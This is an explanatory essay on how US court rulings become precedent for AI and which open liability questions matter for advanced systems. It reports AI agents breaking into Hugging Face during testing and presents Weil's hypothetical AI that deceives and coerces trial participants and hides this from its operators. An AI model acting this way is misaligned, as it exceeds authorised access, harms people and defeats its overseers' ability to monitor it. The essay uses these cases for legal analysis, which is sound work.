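# How Court Decisions on AI Are Shaped, and What They Settle for More Advanced Systems

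## How a ruling on one AI system comes to govern later ones

Courts in many countries now decide disputes about artificial intelligence, such as whether a chatbot's maker must pay for harm to a user or whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted books. Legislatures have given them few rules specific to AI. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), a short study by two University of Florida undergraduates, reports that 1,080 AI-related bills were introduced across the United States in 2025, most of which never became law. Judges therefore apply older doctrines, such as negligence, product liability, defamation and free speech. Tech Policy Press's *Beyond Regulation*, which presents findings from a project tracking AI litigation worldwide, argues that courts are already regulating AI in this way.

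A court decision also becomes a precedent, which later courts must follow or may use as a guide. A ruling about a 2024 chatbot can become the starting point for deciding a dispute about advanced AI, meaning systems markedly more capable and autonomous than those courts have ruled on so far. That is why injured families, advocacy groups, AI companies, state attorneys general and the federal government all try to influence what courts decide. How much a ruling binds or guides later courts depends mostly on which court issued it and at what stage of the case.

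### Which courts must follow which

The United States has federal and state court systems. In the federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals review their work, and the Supreme Court hears a small number of cases it selects from the lower courts. Twelve of the appeals courts each cover a region, called a circuit. Every state has its own trial courts and highest court, usually with an appeals court in between.

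A decision that a lower court must follow is binding authority. A published opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, binds every federal trial judge in those states. It also binds later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit until Congress, the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel changes the rule. For a federal judge in Texas, the same opinion is only persuasive authority, which the judge may follow if the reasoning is convincing. A trial judge's opinion does not bind any other judge, including those on the same court.

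Most claims over injuries from AI products rest on state law, and each state's highest court has final authority over what that state's law means. A federal judge who hears such a claim has to predict how that court would rule. The Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of federal statutes, but state courts generally treat lower federal courts' interpretations as persuasive, not binding. Without a Supreme Court decision, then, no single ruling on AI governs the whole country, and two courts can give opposite answers for years.

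The only part of a binding opinion that later courts must follow is the holding, the part needed to reach the result. Suppose an appeals court lets a negligence claim go ahead because a chatbot company knew that children used its product, and adds that an autonomous agent would raise different issues. The remark about agents is dictum, meaning it wasn't needed to decide the case, so later courts may quote it but don't have to follow it. What judges write about future AI systems will nearly always be dictum, since those systems are not before them. The holding applies to a later system only if the next judge finds the two cases alike. A judge who finds a difference that matters can decline to apply the precedent, which is called distinguishing it, and lawyers will have plenty of differences to argue about when the later system is more capable.

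### How much each kind of ruling settles

Most AI rulings so far come from early in a lawsuit, when a defendant can file a motion to dismiss. This asks the judge to end the case because the law gives the plaintiff no claim, even if the alleged facts are true. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff can appeal, and the question may soon reach a court whose answer binds other courts. If the judge refuses, the ruling establishes only that such a claim can exist. Nobody has proved anything yet, and the judge may reconsider the point later. One such ruling, in May 2025, let part of a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward.

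A defendant who loses such a motion usually has to wait until the case is over before appealing. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) applied that rule to Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content others provide. Thousands of lawsuits allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in young people. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed at once. Such an early appeal, called an interlocutory appeal, is available as of right only if the order conclusively settles a question, the question is important and separate from the merits, and an appeal after final judgment would come too late to protect the right at stake. The court held that Meta did not meet the last condition, because Section 230 is a defense to liability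 rather than a right to avoid trial, and an appeal after final judgment protects that defense well enough.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that small services will now have to pay for evidence-gathering, and perhaps a trial, before they can win on a defense that should have ended the case at the start. That expense is real. The process also delays precedent, because after a trial judge rejects this defense, years may pass before a court whose rulings bind other courts considers the question.

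The same decision shows how much can depend on whether a court's earlier statement was part of its holding or only a remark. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had described Section 230 as immunity from suit, but the panel said the court had used the word "immunity" somewhat loosely. EFF points to *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a larger panel of the court wrote that the law must spare websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". According to the Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230*, that case was decided on whether a housing site had itself created the unlawful questions that it made users answer. Because the timing of appeals did not decide the case, on a strict view the sentence was dictum and the 2026 panel was free to depart from it. EFF notes that the panel did not discuss the case, and its departure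 would have been more convincing if it had.

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that stops conduct, or a law's enforcement, while a case goes on. The judge has to estimate who is likely to win, often with limited evidence, so the final judgment may contradict the ruling. Unlike a refusal to dismiss a case, the ruling can be appealed immediately, so disputes over new technology laws often reach the higher courts at this stage. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on the speech rights of social media platforms, began with injunction requests against laws in Florida and Texas. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, found that judges were still working out, two years later, what *Moody* means for platforms' algorithms.

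On summary judgment, a judge decides a case without a trial, after both sides have gathered evidence, because the facts that matter are not in real dispute. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false statement by ChatGPT. According to Chelle and Ahmad, the court held that a reader could not reasonably take the output as a statement of fact, given the product's repeated disclaimers, and that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious. The ruling is more informative than a refusal to dismiss because it applies law to evidence. But because it comes from a state trial court, no other judge has to follow it.

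Jury verdicts attract the most attention, but they make little law because juries find facts, typically give no reasons, and bind only the parties. *Mixed Signals On The Free Flow Of Information Online* (Fink, 2026) reported that juries in California and New Mexico both found against large social media companies in March 2026. Other plaintiffs can learn from those verdicts what a jury may do, but only the appeals can produce a rule for other courts, because appellate judges review the legal instructions and rulings behind a verdict.

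Binding law comes mostly from published appeals decisions. The losing side in an appeal may ask the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court refuses nearly all such requests. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision standing but sets no precedent, and lawyers are wrong to present it as approval. On 18 May 2026, the Court declined two plaintiffs' request to review a Ninth Circuit ruling that shielded Twitter, now X, from claims over child sexual abuse material, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). The ruling still binds courts in the Ninth Circuit, but the refusal does not indicate the Supreme Court's view.

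### *Zeran v. America Online*

Section 230 also provides the clearest example of an early ruling that came to govern technology that did not yet exist. The facts come from Chief Judge Wilkinson's (1997) opinion in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts joking about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL and an employee promised to take the message down, but more messages appeared. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL, arguing that once the company knew of the hoax it had a duty to remove the posts promptly and screen out new ones.

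Zeran's argument drew on an old distinction between publishers and distributors. Publishers such as newspapers were liable for what they printed because they exercised editorial control, while distributors such as newsstands and libraries were liable only if they knew, or should have known, that the material was unlawful. Under Section 230, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else, but the statute does not mention distributors. Zeran argued that online services could therefore still be liable as distributors once they had notice of unlawful material.

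The trial court disagreed. In the passage that Internet Library reproduces, it reasoned that a distributor who knowingly passes on a defamatory statement is one kind of publisher. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five states from Maryland to South Carolina, affirmed in November 1997 in broader terms. Wilkinson wrote that Section 230 creates immunity to "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from its users, including suits over decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Zeran had sued over defamatory posts, but this wording covered every kind of claim. A critic writing for FindLaw, in *Zeran v. AOL*, complained that the opinion went well beyond both the trial court and the statute in finding a purpose to promote free speech.

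When *Zeran* was decided, it bound the federal courts of five states. It spread because it was first. Justice Thomas (2020), in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, described how later courts cited *Zeran* and adopted its holding as a categorical rule, among them a federal trial court in Texas in 2006, the federal appeals court for New England in 2007 and New York's highest court in 2011. None of these courts had to follow *Zeran*, but once the two appellate courts had adopted its holding, their own lower courts were bound by it. More than 25 years after the decision, JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that every federal circuit to consider the holding had adopted it.

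Courts also applied the rule to later technologies. Wilkinson described an internet of about 40 million users who read messages on bulletin boards. The legal database vLex lists 346 later cases that cite his opinion, including a 2017 trial-court ruling in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over terrorist videos on YouTube. That suit gave the Supreme Court its first chance to say what Section 230 covers. In May 2023, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *A No-Decision Decision*, the Court declined to address the question and left the lower courts' rulings on recommendation algorithms in place.

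It is hard to know how much *Zeran* caused this, since courts that cited the case might have read the statute the same way without it. But the statute could also be read to leave liability for knowing distribution in place. Thomas pointed out that the same 1996 act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even when a third party had created it, which would be odd if Congress had wanted to end that liability. If a court with that view had ruled first, later courts would have had a different opinion to cite.

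Courts did not seriously narrow Section 230 until the 2020s. In 2024, according to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the law did not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. On 10 April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts unanimously let the state's claims about Instagram's design go forward, after interpreting the word "publisher" for itself. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) treats the court's choice to start afresh, after more than a thousand Section 230 decisions, as a sign that it was reasoning toward the result it wanted. Whether the statute covers text that an AI system composes itself is a separate question that is still open.

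### Effects outside the courtroom

Few of the companies a ruling affects will litigate the point themselves. Their lawyers read the opinion and advise them on what to change, such as adding a warning or an age check, or withdrawing a feature. Lawyers tend to advise caution where the law is unclear, so a ruling that binds nobody can still change products across an industry. EFF expects the *Meta* decision to have this effect. It predicts that services that can't count on getting out of lawsuits early will remove users' posts at the first legal threat or filter them in advance.

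A ruling also affects what defendants in other cases will pay to settle. A defendant deciding what to offer multiplies the chance of losing by the likely damages and adds the cost of defending the case. If a claim would bring $10 million in damages and cost $1 million to defend, a company with a 5% chance of losing should pay up to $1.5 million to settle. If a ruling elsewhere raises that chance to 30%, the figure becomes $4 million, whether the ruling is binding or only suggests how judges are thinking. Insurers make a similar calculation across many customers. They can raise premiums, exclude a type of claim, or require safety measures as a condition of coverage, and customers who need the insurance then have to comply even though no court ordered those terms.

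Legislatures can overturn a court's interpretation of a law, but they can also build on it when they write new laws. When Congress created a children's internet domain in 2002, it extended Section 230's protection to those who run it. The House committee's report listed *Zeran*, which a single appeals court had decided five years earlier, among the decisions that had interpreted Section 230 correctly.

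### Countries without binding precedent

The account so far applies to common-law countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Australia. In civil-law countries such as France, Germany and Japan, the law is based on codes, and in most cases a court's decision formally binds only the parties. In practice, lower courts usually follow the highest court, because it will reverse them if they do not, and a consistent line of decisions strongly influences later ones. But a single early ruling by a mid-level court is less likely to set a rule the way *Zeran* did, and scholars' commentaries on the codes have more influence. In the European Union, the Court of Justice's interpretations of EU law bind national courts, so one ruling can settle a question about an EU statute on AI for all member states.

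### Ways to influence a ruling

Matthijs Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists four pathways to shaping court decisions that could set critical precedent for advanced AI:

- legal scholarship that offers new arguments, interpretations, analogies or metaphors for the technology;
- work on the "ordinary meaning" of key legal terms, which judges often consult when a statute does not define its words;
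- seminars and training courses for judges;
- online sources of information that judges may read.

Maas lists these ideas without ranking them or estimating their effects, and the support for them differs considerably. For the first two, Maas cites a review of AI metaphors and a paper on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk" as examples of such work. For the courses and the online sources, Maas cites studies that tried to measure how judges were influenced by economics training and, in a randomized experiment, by Wikipedia.

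All four reach judges from outside any particular case. Maas discusses lawsuits elsewhere in the review, as a way for civil society to put pressure on AI developers. That description leaves out much of what determines precedent. A court can rule only on the questions that parties bring, so the choice of claim, plaintiff and court limits the possible answers. Strategic litigation, also called impact litigation, means bringing or joining a case mainly for its effect beyond the parties. Defendants have as much influence as plaintiffs, because they choose which defenses to raise and can settle a case that looks likely to produce a bad precedent or appeal one that looks promising. People and groups who are not parties can submit written arguments, called friend-of-the-court briefs. In the *Meta* appeal, eleven more states supported the states and other plaintiffs through such briefs, as did a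 coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Common Sense Media and the Tech Justice Law Project.

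## Which open legal questions matter most for more capable AI

Few of the AI disputes that reach US federal courts concern dangerous or autonomous systems. Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched the government's online archive of federal opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept opinions with either term in the first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions dating from 2006 to April 2026. The team developed its categories on small random batches, then used the language model GPT-5 to sort the remaining cases. A hand check of 50 cases agreed closely with GPT-5's sorting.

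| Area of dispute | Opinions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A litigant uses AI to write a court filing |
| Intellectual property | 135 | A company copies books to train a model |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A seller makes false claims about what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | An app collects users' facial geometry without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | A railway relies on AI to monitor its tracks and someone is hurt |
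| Justice and equity | 22 | Hiring software allegedly screens out older applicants |
| Anti-competition | 18 | A platform allegedly uses AI to entrench a monopoly |

In the largest group of opinions, AI is only a tool that someone used in the lawsuit itself. Of the other 342 opinions, 44 involve a dispute over generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, and 38 (11%) concern harmful conduct. Some of those 38 have little to do with safety. In one, a company complained that a client had used its AI service without paying.

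Yu and colleagues compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. About 26% of the incidents fall under system safety, failures and limitations, which has no clear counterpart among the court categories. Discrimination and unequal performance make up another 15% of incidents, but only 22 opinions address them. Intellectual property is the subject of 135 opinions, while the closest incident category contains just two incidents.

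Neither count measures harm directly. The database depends on what people report, and the opinions leave out cases that settle early and everything in state courts, where families have brought many of the suits over suicides involving ChatGPT. But Yu and colleagues explain the gap convincingly. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, suffered or imminent, that the court can remedy. A negligence claim normally requires harm that has already happened, so a near-miss is usually not enough. Arbitration clauses and defenses such as Section 230 end other cases before a judge considers what the AI system did. The number of opinions on a question is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer will matter for advanced AI.

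### Is an AI model a product?

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In most tort cases the plaintiff has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Someone injured by a defective product may not have to prove carelessness. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explained in April 2026 that the inquiry then moves from how people behaved to what they built, including what they trained the system to optimize and which safeguards they left out. This helps plaintiffs less when the defect is in the product's design rather than in a single copy, because many courts ask whether the design was reasonable, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

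A wrongful-death suit in San Francisco shows how a plaintiff might challenge a model's design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and that she died after following it. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give lower authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI could have set a hard limit on prescription advice too. The allegations are unproven, but the argument is good because plaintiffs in design cases often have to show that a safer design was feasible, and OpenAI had already built this kind of limit for another purpose.

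Developers answer that a chatbot supplies information or a service. One of their best precedents is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the free-speech group FIRE recounts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* Two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide that described deadly species as safe. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher, partly because the threat of liability could deter authors from sharing ideas. OpenAI took a similar position in October 2026, when it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The comparison with a book is more persuasive for a single wrong answer about mushrooms than for months of conversation with a system whose maker has tuned it to keep the user engaged.

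*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In May 2025, a federal trial judge let product claims go forward in the Character.AI case. In a Los Angeles case against Meta and Google, the judge let the jury consider whether features such as infinite scroll were defects, and the case ended in a verdict against both companies in March 2026. Meta asked the judge in June to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

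If courts treat AI as a service instead, developers may still face a demanding standard. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the standards of their professions, and as AI systems do more professional work, plaintiffs will have a better case for holding developers to those standards too. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it helped someone represent themselves in a lawsuit.

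The main weakness of the product approach for advanced AI is that product liability generally covers only things that companies sell or distribute. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or from many open-source releases. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone can buy them, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would not apply to this period, which matters a great deal for safety. Negligence has no such limit, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it.

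### When a user harms someone else

Survivors of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and families of the victims have sued OpenAI in federal court. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. After the plaintiffs amended several of the suits, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

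The general rule favors OpenAI, because people ordinarily have no duty to control what a third party does. Courts make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI is not a therapist, though some users confide in ChatGPT as if it were one. The plaintiffs can also argue more broadly that OpenAI added to the danger by building and releasing ChatGPT, and that anyone who creates a risk owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably threatens.

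If OpenAI wins, the ruling's effect on later cases will depend heavily on its grounds. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. If an appeals court held that chatbot developers owe no duty to the victims of their users' crimes, that rule would also protect the developer of a later model that could recognize an attack plan and alert staff, unless a judge found a way to distinguish the cases. A ruling that OpenAI could not have foreseen this particular shooting would be much easier to distinguish.

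Developers will find it harder to call misuse unforeseeable as their models improve. They already test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and a plaintiff could use the results to prove what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan sees this as a serious problem, because the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks that the public relies on them to find. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is not enough on its own and that government or independent experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

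A duty that is too broad would also discourage useful releases. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A developer that has to pay for every misuse, but receives only part of the benefit, may withhold the model from both. A negligence standard suits this problem better than stricter rules do, because a jury can weigh the benefits to others when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

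### Who answers for an autonomous agent?

Under current law, an AI system can't be liable for anything. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which can injure people but are still objects in law. In a ruling that Mike Masnick described on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit similarly said that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the federal hacking statute covers. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense to civil liability.

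Some person or company has to be legally responsible for an AI agent, but it is often unclear which one. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it for a task, and a third sell the result. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, said that an injured person could potentially sue all three. In states with joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full amount from any defendant found liable, who can then seek contributions from the others.

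It is also unclear which law covers a break-in that an AI system commits without anyone intending it. According to Masnick, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online AI repository, during testing in July 2026, and Anthropic then said that its models had done something similar. Nobody had sold those systems for that purpose, so product liability probably would not apply. The hacking statute requires intentional access, and if only people can "access" a computer, a break-in that nobody intended may not violate it. That leaves negligence, which covers property damage well but rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm.

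Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. If a human salesperson had committed the fraud, the employer would have to pay. With the AI agent, no person has committed fraud, and the developer generally has no duty to protect the customer from financial loss, so the customer may have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The proposal would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions in this way.

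Some scholars would instead make companies vicariously liable for their AI agents, as employers are for employees. This is appealing because a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by replacing its staff with software. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrongful, so courts would first have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further and proposes strict or no-fault liability for enterprises. It argues that no one can reliably separate a user's contribution from the system's when an agent adapts as it works. This is a bigger problem for copyright, which depends on who created a work, than for tort. A plaintiff who can show that a company carelessly released an agent need not prove which choices were the machine's.

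*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposals to give AI systems legal duties of their own. But an agent without money can't compensate anyone, and a developer could try to shift blame onto it. If courts or legislatures impose such duties, they will also need to keep the people behind the agent liable.

### Is model output protected speech?

When a court orders someone to pay damages over speech, the government is restricting that speech, and the First Amendment has limited such orders since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). FIRE fears that broad liability for advice would lead developers to cut back the answers people find most useful, on medicine, chemicals or home repair. It cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and suggests that these cases could restrict chatbot users more than any legislation.

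The argument for protecting chatbot output as speech can rest on users' rights, without assuming that machines have any. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology emphasized users' freedom to receive information. Branum warned that without this protection, a government could dictate which political views chatbots may express. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, replied that chatbot output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate a person's thoughts. Branum's position is stronger on this point because a reader's interest in an answer does not depend on what produced it.

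But the families don't need to win that argument. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in the same article that speech can still be unlawful, as incitement and threats are. So can defamation, and in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Treating output as speech would therefore help developers most against negligence claims over information that is wrong or dangerous but otherwise lawful.

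The judge in the Character.AI case declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech. In a related ruling on 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts: Part Deux* (2026) reports that the judge saw the feeds as reflecting users' interests, not as the platforms' own expression. A chatbot company could argue that this ruling doesn't apply to it, because its product writes new text under rules the company chose. The more carefully a developer trains a model to follow published principles, the stronger the developer's claim that the output expresses its views.

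More capable systems will act as well as answer questions, and FIRE accepts that an agent's actions may not have the same protection as information. A model produces text both when it explains how a power grid works and when it logs in and shuts the grid down, but only the explanation resembles a book. If a court held broadly that model output is speech, it would blur this difference and give developers a constitutional argument against safety laws as well as damages. A holding limited to information that people read would avoid most of that risk.

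### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company depends on who provides the information in the chatbot's replies. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company whose chatbot composes an answer seems to fit that description, which would leave it unprotected. The best contrary argument is that the model only rearranges material from its training data and the user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. This is plausible when a model closely summarizes a source, but not when it writes something that no source contains. Mondaq's earlier article, *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, draws a similar line between platforms that use generative AI to moderate posts, which may keep their protection, and those that use it to revise or create content, which may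 lose it.

Bloomberg Government reported that, as of October 2025, no company had used Section 230 as a defense in the chatbot cases. A company that argues that a chatbot's output is its own expression will struggle to also call it someone else's information. The California ruling on feeds suggests that platforms could lose Section 230 protection without gaining First Amendment protection.

A ruling that Section 230 covers generated text would end many of the suits against chatbot companies, but the statute's wording makes such a ruling unlikely. The question should also become less important as systems do more on their own, because someone who sues over an agent emptying a bank account is not treating the developer as a publisher.

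### Is some AI development abnormally dangerous?

People who blast with dynamite have to pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for applying the same rule, called strict liability, to frontier AI. The usual legal test requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Many people use AI, but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so the risk requirement is harder to meet than the one about common use.

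The best argument for strict liability is that negligence may be impossible to prove. A plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, as Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as one. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable system safe, the plaintiff may have no precaution to identify. Negligence also encourages companies to adopt established precautions and then stop, whereas a company that has to pay for any harm its system causes has a reason to look for new ones or delay a release.

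In an article for Lawfare, Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a secondary role and said that regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were available. Ramakrishnan later objected that strict liability charges developers for harm without crediting them for the benefits that others receive. Weil replied that governments can subsidize beneficial work directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others. That is right in principle, but governments rarely target subsidies that precisely, so Ramakrishnan's objection is still partly valid.

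Ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. Judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, so an appeals court could settle the question for a whole state. A plaintiff who argued for strict liability over a current chatbot would probably lose, because few judges would consider the physical danger high enough. Lawyers for a later plaintiff could still make the argument, but they would first have to distinguish that decision.

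### Punitive damages after a near-miss

Strict liability still would not make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted it or destroyed the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, by letting plaintiffs collect punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and are added to the compensatory damages that repay the plaintiff's loss.

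In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), which is divided among the participants so that each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for the harm suffered.

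For cases in which plaintiffs have different injuries, Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected uninsurable harm, judged by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the injury would halve the risk, and 0 if halving the injury would not change the risk. EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

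In the drug trial, everyone has the same injury, so EP / EA is 1 and the formula gives each participant $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), again $20 million. Suppose the system also made a billing error that cost 100 other people $100,000 each and had nothing to do with any catastrophic risk. CT doubles to $20 million and EA falls to 0.5. Each trial participant still gets $2 billion × ($100,000 / $20 million) × (1 / 0.5), or $20 million, and the billing victims get no punitive damages. This stops developers from reducing their punitive damages by fixing only errors that pose no catastrophic risk.

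The example leaves out the chance that no near-miss ever happens. Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm that actually occurred. If the developer saw only a one-in-ten chance of an accident like the drug trial, the expected cost of a $2 billion award would be $200 million, a tenth of the risk it is supposed to cover. Covering the whole risk would take a $20 billion award, and Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works poorly if companies expect few near-misses, and that companies might learn to prevent near-misses without making a catastrophe less likely.

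The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is uncertain. At 0.02%, each participant would get $2 million, and at 2%, $200 million. Weil suggests testing whether a model could carry out particular catastrophic actions and how likely it would be to do so. He thinks rough estimates are good enough if juries are not consistently biased in one direction. But AI risk experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, and much of the evidence would come from tests that developers could decide not to run.

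US law presents more immediate obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff often could not prove against a developer that sincerely believed its system was safe. State courts and legislatures could drop that requirement, but they can't drop the limits the Supreme Court has set under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, each participant would get $900,000 in punitive damages, and the total of $90 million would cover less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

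The Court has sometimes considered harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 in actual damages, and the main opinion considered how much the defendant's scheme could have cost. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims in Weil's calculation are people outside the lawsuit whom the system never injured. A court in 2026 would almost certainly reject punitive damages as large as the proposal needs.

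Weil recognizes most of these barriers and considers legislation a more likely route than the courts. The announcement of a February 2026 talk at Harvard College listed punitive damages, strict liability, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance requirement looks the most practical of the three because it doesn't depend on a near-miss and isn't subject to the limits on punitive damages.

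### How to rank the questions

Anyone choosing among these questions with advanced AI in mind should ask whether the answer would still apply to a far more capable system, how much it would change what developers do, who could reverse it, and whether a current case is likely to produce it. A very important question may still be a bad one to bring to court now.

The questions that deserve the most attention are whether AI developers owe a duty to people harmed by a user's misuse and whether AI output counts as speech. The Florida suits already raise the question of duty, and the answer would affect almost every way a powerful model could help someone do harm, but a legislature could change it. A Supreme Court decision on speech would also affect whether states can require safety measures or disclosures, and only the Court itself or a constitutional amendment could undo it. The difficulty of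 reversing such a decision is a reason to put speech first, although a court is more likely to rule soon on duty.

The question of who is responsible for what AI agents do comes next and may eventually matter most. No single case will settle it, because judges have to work through it one statute and one kind of claim at a time. Whether AI counts as a product matters a great deal to families suing today, but less for systems that never leave the developer. Whether AI is abnormally dangerous could change developers' behavior more than any of these questions, so it is better left until a plaintiff has strong evidence of physical danger that careful developers could not remove. Section 230 ranks last for advanced AI, though it matters to the companies now in court.

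## Choosing who sues, for what and in which court

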